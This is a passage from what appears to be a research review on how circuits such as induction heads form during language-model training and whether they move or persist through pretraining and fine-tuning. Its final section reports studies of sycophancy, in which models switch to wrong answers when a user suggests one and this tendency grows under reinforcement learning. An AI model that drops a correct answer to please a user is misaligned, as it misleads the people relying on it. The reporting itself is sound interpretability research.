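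Masking did not eliminate copying, though. At the end of training, the masked model was still about a third as accurate as the ordinary model on random repeats. A stricter version that also masked near-repeats cut this accuracy by 89 per cent. That model still learned many of the 34 tasks, although it did worse than the ordinary model under standard scoring. The experiments make it unlikely that these tasks depend on the abrupt formation of many strong induction heads, but a few weak ones may still contribute. The main comparison used one random seed, but two further seeds and a model of 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

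### Clamping parts of the circuit during training

Singh and colleagues used a more precise intervention, which they call clamping. They held chosen activations at their ideal values from the start of training and observed how quickly the model learned the rest.

In their task, the model sees two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image that matches one of the first two. For the sequence A 0 B 1 A, the answer is 0. The task used 50 characters and five labels. The labels were random in each sequence, so the model had to find the answer in the context. The model had two attention layers with eight heads each and no MLP blocks. Its accuracy stayed at about 50 per cent while it chose between the two labels it had seen, then rose abruptly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

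The finished model was highly redundant. Removing any second-layer head except the strongest, Head 3, made almost no difference. Head 3 alone achieved about 98 per cent accuracy, and so did the other seven heads together. The first layer had three previous-token heads, and each could support at least one of the strongest induction heads.

To explain the abrupt change, Singh and colleagues started with a toy model in which three quantities must be learned together. A version with single numbers has the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$. Gradient descent then increases $a$ at a speed of $bc(1-abc)$, so $a$ can hardly move while $b$ and $c$ are small. If all the free numbers start at 0.1, the results are as follows, in arbitrary units of time:

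| Held at 1 throughout | Initial speed of $a$ | Time for $a$ to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 8.1 |
| $c$ | 0.10 | 1.7 |
| $b$ and $c$ | 0.90 | 0.6 |

In the first two cases, $a$ speeds up before it slows down, which produces a plateau followed by a jump. In the last case, $a$ moves fastest at the start and there is no jump. A smooth curve under clamping therefore suggests that the remaining part contains no interacting parts of its own.

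They applied the same reasoning to the induction circuit, using a version of the model with only Head 3 active in the second layer:

| What they clamped | How the loss fell |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| One first-layer head's attention to the previous token | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer operation | Plateau, then a drop over about 75,000 iterations |
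| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer and copying | Close to smooth |
| Everything needed to attend to the right label | Smooth |

They concluded that three subcircuits interact to produce the jump. One attends to the previous token and carries its information forward, one matches the query to the right key, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier work had focused on how the model attends to the right token and often assumed that copying was easy.

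The division also explained delays in learning. Having more characters to distinguish slowed the learning of the matching subcircuit but not of copying, while having more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the jump in the full model, so the part responsible could not have been identified from the jump's timing alone.

Checkpoints from an ordinary run were less informative. When Singh and colleagues supplied perfect attention at each saved checkpoint and measured the loss, copying also appeared to develop in a jump. It developed smoothly only when they supplied perfect attention throughout training. In the ordinary run, the copying subcircuit had learned alongside an immature matching subcircuit, and correcting the matching afterwards could not undo the effects.

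*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes a related test on a simplified model whose training can be summarised by 19 quantities. Training only the three that make up an induction head, while holding the other 16 at zero, still produced the head, slightly sooner than usual. Those 16 were evidently not needed for the head to start forming.

These models are tiny, and clamping makes parts of the problem artificially easy. The first-layer clamp supplied two kinds of information separately, though they are normally mixed in the residual stream. Clamping also requires knowing the ideal activations, which is feasible for an induction circuit but not for most capabilities of a large language model.

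### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

When the ideal activations are unknown, researchers can take them from a later checkpoint. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. For each run, they found the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one just before it. They ran both on the same prompt and replaced one head's attention pattern in the earlier model with the pattern from the later one, leaving the earlier model's value vectors and all its other parameters unchanged.

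They ranked the heads by how much patching each one's attention pattern raised the probability of the right answer, then patched up to 16 of the best together. This recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. The rest of the earlier model could therefore already use the right attention pattern, but the model did not yet produce it. For repeated text, the earlier model needed both a previous-token head and a head that copied.

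Baherwani and colleagues chose the heads using the same prompt on which they measured the improvement. Sixteen heads selected this way would probably produce a smaller improvement on a new prompt. The patch shows only what differed between two checkpoints, usually 1,000 steps apart, not what caused the attention patterns to develop.

Baherwani and colleagues used artificial tasks with a known ideal attention pattern. In one, a model had to work out the rule by which a row of coloured cells changed and predict the next row. With 512 cells in a row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they biased the attention scores towards the right cells during training, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps. This is strong evidence that attention was the bottleneck in that task, though the right cells were always in the same relative positions, unlike the tokens that an induction head must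 find.

### Putting old parameters back

A researcher can also return part of a finished model to an earlier state. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, reset one layer of a trained network to its initial values, kept the others unchanged, and tested the network without retraining. They describe a layer as robust if resetting it did not hurt performance and critical if it did. They could also reset a layer to its values at any saved checkpoint, which shows how late in training its changes still mattered.

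Many of the robust layers had barely changed during training, but some had changed a lot. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019), which applies the same test to simulated robots, notes that the later layers of common image classifiers tended to change a lot, yet could be reset with little loss of performance, in some cases all the way to their random starting values. A large change in a layer's weights is therefore poor evidence that the layer learned the task.

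If resetting a layer to its values from an earlier checkpoint doesn't hurt performance, the finished network can evidently do without whatever that layer learned after that checkpoint. A drop in performance is harder to interpret, because the layer may have been essential or its old values may no longer fit the layers around it.

In a simple case of the second kind, one part of a model multiplies its input by $p$, the next part multiplies the result by $q$, and the task is to return the original input. An early checkpoint with $p=q=1$ and a later one with $p=q=-1$ both do this perfectly, but combining $p$ from one with $q$ from the other reverses the sign of every answer, even though neither part has lost or gained anything the task needs. In a real network, the directions in which one layer writes and the next layer reads can rotate in the same way. Ge and colleagues saw features of the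 Pythia models rotate by almost 90 degrees around step 1,000, so swaps across that point are especially risky.

Singh and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried clamping parameters. They took fully trained first layers from three runs with different seeds and trained a new second layer on top of each. All three first layers contained working previous-token heads, but the second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same initialisation, so they clamped activations instead.

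### Separating the hidden states from the output matrix

The last step in a language model's computation offers a cleaner place to swap. The final hidden state $h$ is the vector that remains in the residual stream after the last layer and a final normalisation. The model's output matrix, or readout, has one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, and the token's logit is $h\cdot w_v$. If the hidden state goes from $h$ to $h'$ between two checkpoints, and the row from $w_v$ to $w'_v$, the change in the logit is

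$$h'\cdot w'_v-h\cdot w_v=(h'-h)\cdot w_v+h\cdot(w'_v-w_v)+(h'-h)\cdot(w'_v-w_v)$$

An answer can improve because the hidden state changed, the readout changed, or both did. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these possibilities by scoring the hidden states from one checkpoint with readouts from others. They also trained probes on the hidden states to find out what information those states contained, regardless of the readout.

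In one test, Pythia 1B had to choose between "are" and "is" after phrases such as "The keys to the cabinet". At step 512, a probe distinguished singular from plural subjects 97 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent before training, but the model's readout was right only 50 per cent of the time, no better than chance. By step 2,000, both were right 100 per cent of the time.

The readout's late development explains only part of the gap at step 512. The best readout from any other intermediate checkpoint scored only 49 per cent on the step-512 hidden states, so the hidden states probably also had to change before the information could affect the answer.

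At step 1,000, replacing the model's own readout with the final one seemed to work, raising accuracy from 80.0 to 92.5 per cent on the same hidden states. He and colleagues then controlled for the fit between the parts by rotating the final readout to match the step-1,000 readout as closely as possible, using orthogonal Procrustes alignment. A rotation preserves the lengths of the readout's rows and the angles between them, so any advantage that came from how the readout arranged words relative to one another should largely have survived. Instead, accuracy fell to 56.6 per cent.

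The gain therefore depended on the orientation of the final readout's rows, so it is weak evidence that this readout had learned something about agreement that the earlier one lacked. However, the control's rotation was fitted to the whole vocabulary, so it may misalign the few directions that distinguish "are" from "is". A swap that gives the same result with and without alignment is much easier to trust.

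Swaps scored on predicting ordinary text passed this check. On Wikipedia text in nine languages, the step-1,000 readout lowered the loss of the step-256 hidden states by 1.50 nats and that of the step-512 states by 0.15. After alignment, a later readout than the model's own was still best. But most of the improvement came from languages that are rare in Pythia's training data. For English, the best available readout lowered the loss at step 256 by only 0.05 nats, and the step-1,000 readout raised it by 0.73.

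To test whether the readout's speed of learning mattered, He and colleagues trained small models that differed only in the learning rate of the readout matrix. They compared a probe for how common the next token was with the model's predictions of the same thing. The early gap between the two was larger when the readout learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal learning rate and at four times that rate, but only by step 2,048 at a quarter of it. In the slowest run, applying the step-512 readout to the step-256 hidden states lowered the loss by 0.91 nats, and the gain remained after alignment. In the fastest run, each checkpoint's own readout worked best.

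The final losses of these runs were within 0.06 nats of one another, so a setting that hardly affects the finished model can change when a capability becomes visible. Each setting was run only once, in a model of 31 million parameters. The readout makes up 42 per cent of that model's parameters, compared with about 10 per cent in Pythia 1B, so the effect may be smaller in larger models. For induction heads, researchers can easily check a date based on the model's answers against its attention scores, which do not pass through the readout.

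### When the capability forms somewhere else

Blocking a component before the capability forms directly tests whether the capability depends on that location. Singh and colleagues did this by training their model with only one second-layer head active, once for each of the eight heads. Head 3, the strongest in the normal run, was inactive from the start in seven of the eight runs. The model still learned the task almost perfectly every time, but later than in the normal run.

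Head 3 learned the task in the normal run, where it formed first and became the strongest head, but the task did not require that particular head. In every run, a second-layer head used information from the first layer to find and copy the right label. A researcher could apply this description of the kind of component and its place in the circuit to another run.

Which head takes on the role may depend partly on the random initialisation. Head 3 was also the fastest to learn when trained alone, though the order of the other heads did not match the order in which they formed in the full model. Şahin and colleagues found weak evidence of the same effect in their billion-parameter model. They took the output of an early layer at step 5,000, which contained information about previous tokens, and fed it into the randomly initialised model. The highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122,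 and the three highest-scoring heads were all among the top five at the end of normal training. The scores are small, but they suggest that some heads start out slightly more likely than others to become induction heads.

Blocking a component during training can also show that it is harder to replace. Chen and colleagues found that BERT developed a pattern of attention between grammatically related words just before its grammar improved. Barez and colleagues report that suppressing this pattern during training delayed the improvement. By contrast, in the masking experiment by Şahin and colleagues, the model learned abstract tasks on schedule with far fewer induction heads. Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task that the examples illustrate, still developed in that model and remained important for these tasks. Strong induction heads may normally appear before function-vector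 heads, but they do not seem to be necessary for function-vector heads to develop.

If blocking a head during training delays a capability, the delay must be compared with a control, because removing any head reduces the model's capacity. Lan and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers also showed that the rest of a network adjusts when one part cannot learn. A sensible design would start several continuations from a checkpoint saved before the capability forms, which Barez and colleagues call a forked-run experiment. Some would block the suspected head, some would block a random head in the same layer, and some would block nothing but use a different order of training data. The last group matters because runs that split early in training can reach quite different solutions by chance. The researcher would then score every head in every continuation. If blocking the suspected head delays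 the capability no more than blocking a random one, and another head takes over its role, then learning the capability did not depend on that particular head.

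## Whether a capability stays in place during further pretraining

If an experimenter blocks one induction head throughout training, another head can learn its role. In long pretraining runs, heads also replace one another without any intervention. Many capabilities form early, which leaves plenty of time for this to happen. Pythia 1B, for example, has a strong induction head by step 1,000, with more than 99 per cent of its training left.

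### Different heads, same algorithm

In 2024, Tigges and colleagues looked for such changes in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They followed four simple tasks through 300 billion tokens of training and searched for the circuits that perform them. Two of the tasks were subject–verb agreement and indirect object identification, the earlier example in which John gives a drink to Mary. The other two were choosing a pronoun to match a name and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year.

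Once a model had learned a task, its performance on that task rarely fell much, but the attention heads responsible were less stable. In Pythia 160M, head 6 in layer 4 began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head specialised in sequences, for example by raising the probability of "12" after "11". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in the last layer gained it.

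To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues first worked out how the finished Pythia 160M identifies the indirect object:

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. In larger Pythia models, duplicate-token heads, which attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, also do this.
2. S-inhibition heads pass the information on to the name-mover heads, steering them away from "John".
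3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the logit of "John".

They then measured the importance of each step with path patching, which changes what one component sends to another without changing its other connections. For the second step, they cut off the S-inhibition heads' influence on the name-mover heads and recorded the fall in the logit difference. They divided this by the fall from cutting off everything that could influence the name-mover heads. If the two falls were 1.2 and 2.0, for example, the S-inhibition heads would account for 60 per cent.

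At each checkpoint, the researchers selected the heads again, counting a head only if it behaved like its type and if removing it lowered the logit difference. The test therefore measures whether the same roles still matter, whichever heads fill them. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. The scores did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed.

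This is good evidence that the outline of the algorithm stayed the same, but weaker evidence about the details, because a score of 60 per cent leaves a lot of influence unexplained, and that part could have changed. The test also covers only one task in one family of models. Tigges and colleagues think it very possible that harder tasks, which a model can solve in more ways, would show different trends.

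The set of components in each circuit generally changed less between successive checkpoints in larger models, although the circuit for pronouns changed considerably even late in training.

### How much of the first induction circuit survives

Xu asked the same question about induction heads in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu listed every head that passed the selectivity threshold of 50 at eight to ten checkpoints of each model, then measured the Jaccard overlap between the first and last lists. This is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one.

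| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens by which about two thirds of the final heads had passed | 6 billion | 10 billion | 41 billion |
| The same, as a share of training | 2.0% | 0.3% | 0.8% |
| Overlap between first and final circuits | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

Most of the final heads therefore appeared very early, but the first and final circuits had only about a third of their combined heads in common. In Pythia 1B, for example, five heads passed the threshold at 6.3 billion tokens, including two of the final three. The other three later fell below it, and one new head joined. The two circuits thus share two of six distinct heads, or 0.33.

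The two most selective heads in OLMoE's first circuit fell in selectivity from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1, while another head rose from 25 to 165. In OLMo 1B, the first circuit's only head stayed, and the overlap is low because the circuit grew to three heads. An overlap of 0.33 can therefore mean replacement or growth, and reporting how many components left and how many joined helps distinguish the two.

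Attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token, accumulated during pretraining. Their number rose from 7 to 63 in Pythia 1B and from 11 to 202 in OLMo 1B. Xu found no head in any of the three models that stopped being a sink after becoming one.

### What became of the heads that dropped out

A head can lose the induction pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by removing groups of heads at the checkpoint where the circuit formed and again at the end of training. The table gives the change in accuracy on the induction test, in percentage points.

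| Heads removed | At formation | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B: three early heads that became attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B: the final circuit | | −3.8 |
| OLMoE: early heads that lost the induction pattern | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE: heads that joined late | −1.7 | −4.3 |
| OLMoE: layer 6, head 1 alone, now a duplicate-token head | | −3.1 |
| OLMoE: layer 10, head 2 alone, now an attention sink | | −0.3 |

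The heads that switched to attending to the first token no longer mattered on this test. Those that switched to duplicate tokens still did, even though they no longer attended to the token that the model had to copy. Xu's explanation is that they had moved to an earlier step of induction, finding the previous occurrence of the current token. The standard two-head circuit does not need a separate head for this step, so the ablation evidence that these heads matter is stronger than the case for Xu's explanation.

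OLMoE's final accuracy was only 4.8 per cent, so removing either the early heads or the late ones eliminated most of it. The late heads seem to have joined a circuit that still depended on some of the early ones, because removing the early heads would have done little damage if the late ones had replaced them.

Xu again used groups of random heads as controls. The drop in accuracy was more than five standard deviations larger than the controls' average for both layer 6, head 1 and the OLMoE head that had always attended to duplicates. It was 2.9 standard deviations larger for Pythia 1B's final circuit, which is a less reliable result with only four to eight control groups.

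Pythia 1B and OLMoE both got considerably worse on this test while their heads were changing, although Xu describes the induction capability as stable. When Pythia 1B's three early heads formed, removing them lowered accuracy by 10.2 points, so accuracy at that time must have been at least 10.2 per cent. By the end of training it was about 4 per cent. OLMoE's accuracy also fell by more than half. The test uses random tokens, which are unlike ordinary text, so the models may not have become any worse at copying in real passages. Testing both checkpoints on natural text would help to settle this.

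Each model also comes from a single training run, and only OLMoE had heads that turned to duplicates. Xu therefore presents the two outcomes as things that can happen to a head, and does not expect the same heads to change in another run.

### Agreement moves to other heads and fewer neurons

In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tested subject–verb agreement in ten runs of Pythia 410M and one of Pythia 1B. They used pairs such as "The guard near the doctors" and "The guards near the doctors", and counted a pair as correct only if the model preferred the right verb for both. At step 512, every model got less than 2 per cent of the pairs right. By step 2,000, Pythia 1B got 99 per cent, and the median for the 410M runs was 97 per cent. By the end of training, these figures had fallen to 95 and 92 per cent.

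They scored each head in two ways. Necessity is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that disappears when they replace the head's output with its average. Sufficiency is how far the preference moves when they swap in the head's output from the other sentence, as a percentage of the effect of changing the subject itself. In the finished Pythia 1B, the preference is 3.48 on a logarithmic scale. Replacing the output of head 7 in layer 13 with its average reduces the preference to 1.15, a necessity of 67 per cent. Swapping in the head's output from the other sentence moves the preference to −1.25, about 68 per cent of the way to that sentence's value of −3.48.

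Yao and colleagues also looked for the neurons that process the subject's number. They ranked all the MLP neurons at the subject's position with relevance patching, a gradient-based estimate of each neuron's effect. They then intervened on the top-ranked neurons to find the smallest group with at least 50 per cent necessity and sufficiency. Here are the results for Pythia 1B, with each head's score being the lower of its necessity and sufficiency:

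| Step | Neurons in the group | Also in the previous group | Layer 15, head 7 | Layer 15, head 2 | Layer 13, head 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | | 49% | 31% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 70 | 51% | 24% | 12% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 40 | 43% | 18% | 22% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 21 | 25% | 15% | 41% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 20 | 9% | 14% | 55% |
| 143,000 | 31 | 29 | 4% | 14% | 67% |

The model could do the task by step 2,000, but the head that eventually carried most of the information contributed almost nothing then. The shift to that head was gradual, with three heads contributing around step 8,000. A researcher who examined only that checkpoint could reasonably conclude that agreement depends on all three.

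The neurons were more stable. The group shrank quickly at first, and most of the neurons in each smaller group had belonged to the larger one before it. Of the 21 neurons in the group at step 18,000, 18 were still in it at the end.

Yao and colleagues then traced which head each neuron worked through. They measured a neuron's effect on the verb, then again while holding one head's input from that neuron's position fixed. The difference is the part of the effect that passes through that head. Early neurons acted mainly through head 7 in layer 15, and many of the same neurons later acted through head 7 in layer 13. The neurons could switch heads because every head in a later layer reads from the residual stream.

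The group of neurons also shrank in most of the 410M runs. In one run, it went from 766 neurons at step 2,000 to 15 at step 18,000 and 12 at the end. In the typical run, about 85 per cent of the neurons in the smallest group were in every group from step 8,000 onwards. But in two of the runs, the group roughly doubled late in training after shrinking earlier.

In two other runs, which had spikes in their training loss, the set of neurons changed almost completely between steps 50,000 and 143,000. One run went from 12 neurons to 30, with none in common, and the other went from 35 to 255, with only one in common. The first run kept its accuracy on agreement, while the second lost much of its ability and had to relearn it. Neurons therefore often persist, but they can be replaced even when the model's behaviour hardly changes.

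The counts cover only the subject's position, so some of the apparent shrinkage could be due to computation moving to other positions. By the end of training, head 7 in layer 13 also took a substantial part of its information from the preposition. With a stricter threshold of 70 per cent, Pythia 1B's group grew again at the final checkpoint, which Yao and colleagues attribute to neurons at the position where the model predicts the verb. They suggest that a diffuse early circuit helps a sparser one form, but they have not tested this explanation.

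### Heads that change function and abilities that fade

A head may also drop out of one circuit because it has taken on a different role. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 language models. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that a prompt's examples illustrate.

To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged each head's output over many prompts for the same task. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed the task correctly, and replaced the head's output with its average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both functions, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent.

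The separation developed during training. Many function-vector heads started with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function. Induction cannot be the only route, since function-vector heads still developed in Şahin and colleagues' masking experiment.

This matters for Xu's results too, because Xu sorted heads by where they attend on random tokens, which give a function-vector head no task to summarise. A head that looks like an inert attention sink on that test could be important when the prompt contains worked examples. To show that a head no longer has any function, a researcher would need to ablate it on a much wider range of text.

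In some artificial settings, the capability itself disappears. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained transformers on data where a model could either find the answer in the prompt (in-context learning) or memorise it in its weights. In-context learning appeared first and later gave way to memorisation, while the training loss kept falling. They saw this across a range of model sizes and datasets.

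*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the two strategies as both competing and cooperating during training. The later strategy still made some use of the context. In-context learning persisted when the queried item exactly matched one of the examples in the context, so the training data can determine whether the capability lasts.

These experiments show that neither a falling loss nor continued success on the training task proves that a model still has the original capability. A test for the capability must require the strategy behind it. For example, a test of in-context learning could give familiar items new labels that appear only in the prompt.

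### When the training data change

The induction circuit of one small model stayed in place during further training. Xu took a GPT-2-style model with 124 million parameters that had been trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text, and continued training it on OpenWebText, another such collection. The same five heads passed the induction threshold before and after, an overlap of 1.00. Their selectivity stayed roughly constant, as did the share of heads that were attention sinks.

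This result is compatible with the turnover in larger models. The second stage covered only about 0.5 billion tokens, whereas almost 294 billion separated Pythia 1B's first induction circuit from its last. The two collections are also similar English text, and the model was already well trained when the data changed. Xu acknowledges that code, other languages or a longer run might produce a different result. The experiment shows that a modest change of data does not by itself remove an established circuit, at least within 0.5 billion tokens.

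Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, which was trained on about 4 trillion tokens. Eight came from the main stage of pretraining and two from the end of shorter runs on selected data with a decaying learning rate. They measured how similar the circuits for individual examples were within each checkpoint, but did not compare circuits between checkpoints. They used EAP-IG to find a circuit for each example, then calculated how much of that circuit was made up of components that appeared in the circuits of at least 95 per cent of the examples.

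This share was 44 to 67 per cent, depending on the task, during the first 32 billion tokens. It then declined, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens. For the rest of the main stage, it was 19 to 26 per cent for indirect object identification and lower for the other tasks. The set of components the model used apparently came to vary more between examples of the same task. If so, a circuit averaged over many examples would describe each example less well.

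The effect of removing the shared components also changed. For indirect object identification, Li and Subramani compared the damage from removing the larger circuits they found with that from removing random components. From 9 billion tokens to the end of the main stage, the difference was 50 to 70 per cent of the model's accuracy. After the final runs on selected data, it was 9 to 13 per cent.

This could mean that the final runs moved the task to other components or spread it more widely. But the difference would also shrink if the random removals did more damage. The model has only 272 components at this level of detail, and removing a handful at random can do a lot of damage. To tell which occurred, a researcher could remove the old circuit from the new checkpoint and compare the results directly.

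### Telling a move from noise

Two searches can return different circuits even if the model has not changed. A researcher can measure this variation by splitting the test examples in half and searching for a circuit with each half at the same checkpoint. If those two circuits have an overlap of 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between circuits from different checkpoints would be little evidence of change, whereas 0.2 would be much stronger evidence. It is best to measure the same-checkpoint overlap at both checkpoints, because results like those for OLMo 2 suggest that it can fall during training.

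The search method must also stay the same across checkpoints. In five finished models, Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with relevance patching, the method that Yao and colleagues used for neurons. For the same task in the same model, the circuits of heads and MLP blocks that the two methods found overlapped by only 0.23 on average. Someone who switched methods between checkpoints could easily mistake this difference for a large move of the capability.

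Thresholds can create false turnover when a component's score is near the cut-off. A head whose score drops from 51 to 49 has barely changed, but it leaves the list. Xu repeated the comparison with thresholds from 30 to 100, and the overlap stayed between 0.2 and 0.5. OLMoE's strongest heads fell from over 150 to 3 or less, which would count as a change at any sensible threshold.

The overlap expected by chance also depends on the size of the circuits. If an early circuit has $a$ components, a late one has $b$, and the model has $N$ in total, two random selections of these sizes would share $ab/N$ components on average. For Pythia 1B's induction heads, this is $5\times3/128$, or about 0.12 heads. The expected overlap is about 0.02, and the probability of sharing two or more heads by chance is about 0.4 per cent. The actual overlap of 0.33 is well above chance but far from complete.

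For larger circuits, the same figure could mean nothing. If each circuit contains a fraction $p$ of the components, the overlap expected by chance is approximately

$$J_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p}{2-p}$$

The expected overlap (intersection over union) between two randomly selected circuits is about 0.05 if each contains a tenth of the model, but 0.33 if each contains half. Random selection is also too weak a baseline for some circuits. Li and Subramani's EAP-IG circuits contained roughly a tenth of the components, but circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. It is therefore useful to also compare the early circuit with a different task's circuit at the later checkpoint. If the early agreement circuit resembles the late arithmetic circuit as closely as it resembles the late agreement circuit, the overlap is weak evidence that the agreement circuit stayed in place.

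Jaccard overlap also falls when a circuit shrinks. Pythia 1B had 555 agreement neurons at step 2,000 and 83 at step 5,000, with 70 in both groups. The overlap is only 0.12 (70/568), although 84 per cent of the smaller group came from the larger one. Reporting both figures distinguishes a circuit that has shrunk from one that has moved.

Finally, the researcher should ablate the old and the new components at both times. If the capability has moved completely, only the old components matter at the earlier time and only the new ones at the later time. In the earlier example where $v$ gradually replaces $u$, removing either does damage halfway through, so a mixed result may mean the move is still under way. It may also mean the circuit needs both parts, as seems likely in OLMoE.

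Both ablations need random controls and a continuous score. It also helps to remove the old and new components together, since either group may compensate for the loss of the other. Xu showed that the early heads in Pythia 1B had become inert but did not report the effect of removing the late heads when the capability first formed, so the test for a complete move is only partly done.

### The answer depends on the unit

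The ten runs of Pythia 410M give different answers depending on how precisely one describes the location. Here is how many of them changed between step 2,000 and the end of training, according to Yao and colleagues' head scores:

| What might have changed | Runs in which it changed |
|---|---|
| The set of three leading heads | 10 |
| The single leading head | 6 |
| The layer of the leading head | 5 |
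| Whether the leading head was in the last third of the layers | 0 |

Subject-verb agreement thus depended on a late attention head throughout all ten runs, but in only four did it still depend on the same head at the end. The algorithm may have changed even less, since some late head always carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb.

In Pythia 1B, the leading head changed while most of the important neurons stayed, so smaller units do not always show more movement. Whole MLP blocks can also look stable just because they belong to the circuits for many tasks. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to the circuits for all six of their tasks in Llama 3.2 3B, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Such a block would probably appear in both an early and a late circuit for any task, even if the task came to use different neurons inside it.

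Their neuron circuits were much more task-specific. Averaged over tasks and five models, removing a task's own neurons lowered accuracy by 29 percentage points more than removing another task's neurons did. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 points. But the neurons also varied a lot from one example to the next, so comparing two small samples of the same task could make it look as if the capability had moved when it hadn't.

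Whether to track the algorithm or individual heads depends on how the results will be used. Knowing that the algorithm persists is enough to explain roughly how a later model does a task, but monitoring or editing a particular head requires evidence about that head at the checkpoint in use. In Pythia 1B, for example, the head that scored highest on agreement at step 2,000 had a score of only 4 per cent by the end of training.

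## Whether a capability stays in place through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a language model on example answers, train it to prefer some answers to others, and then apply reinforcement learning, which makes answers that earn a high score more likely. These stages use much less data than pretraining, but they change the data and the objective far more abruptly than switching between two collections of web text does. Whether capabilities move during these stages also matters in practice, because several training methods find the components behind a skill and then update only those.

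### The same circuit with stronger heads

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that capabilities stay in place through fine-tuning. The models read a list of what was in each of seven boxes, such as "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and had to complete "Box F contains the".

They used path patching to find a circuit of 72 attention heads in Llama-7B. Some of these heads work out where in the list the right box appears, others carry that position to the end of the prompt, and a last group uses it to find the object and copy it. Prakash and colleagues then tested the same 72 heads in three models that other developers or they themselves had fine-tuned from Llama-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average:

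| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. Random sets of 72 heads scored 1 per cent or less.

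To find out where the improvement came from, they ran Llama-7B and a fine-tuned model on the same prompt and copied head outputs from the fine-tuned model into Llama-7B. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the fine-tuned model's accuracy. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit the position also raised its accuracy a lot.

This is good evidence that much of the capability still depends on the old heads. But when Prakash and colleagues searched for circuits in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. The additional heads seemed to play the same roles as the old ones. The patching experiment also cannot identify which parameters changed, because a head's output depends on every layer below it. The circuit comparison could not detect changes in the MLP blocks, because Prakash and colleagues left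 all of them in place throughout.

Two other studies from the same period suggested that an ability can survive fine-tuning even when the behaviour disappears. Jain and colleagues worked with small transformers whose abilities they knew in advance, including some compiled from a program directly into weights. Fine-tuning typically added a thin "wrapper" on top of an ability, and a few more training steps could restore it. Lee and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make GPT-2 less toxic. The components that promote toxic text were still there, but the model had learned to bypass them, and a simple change to the weights restored the toxic output.

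### Heads that persist while their use changes

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed an unwanted behaviour through post-training. A model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong option if the user adds "I think the answer is B". Other cues, such as a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, have the same effect. In three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Gupta and colleagues reset eight heads to the outputs they had produced without the cue. This reversed 69 to 92 per cent of the switches across four kinds of cue, while resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 per cent.

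They then copied the base model's query and output weights for the important heads into the aligned model, and the rate of switching barely changed. Next, they fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as one trained on 939,000 examples. The eight heads they had found in Meta's aligned version accounted for 54 to 73 per cent of the new switches. A small amount of generic training had therefore activated heads that already existed.

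The final reinforcement-learning stage made cues more influential in 12 of 13 comparisons. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues swapped attention patterns between checkpoints from before and after this stage, in six middle layers just below the first heads that attend to the suggested option. In Tülu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, the swap moved the effect of a suggested answer 61 to 73 per cent of the way to the other checkpoint's level.

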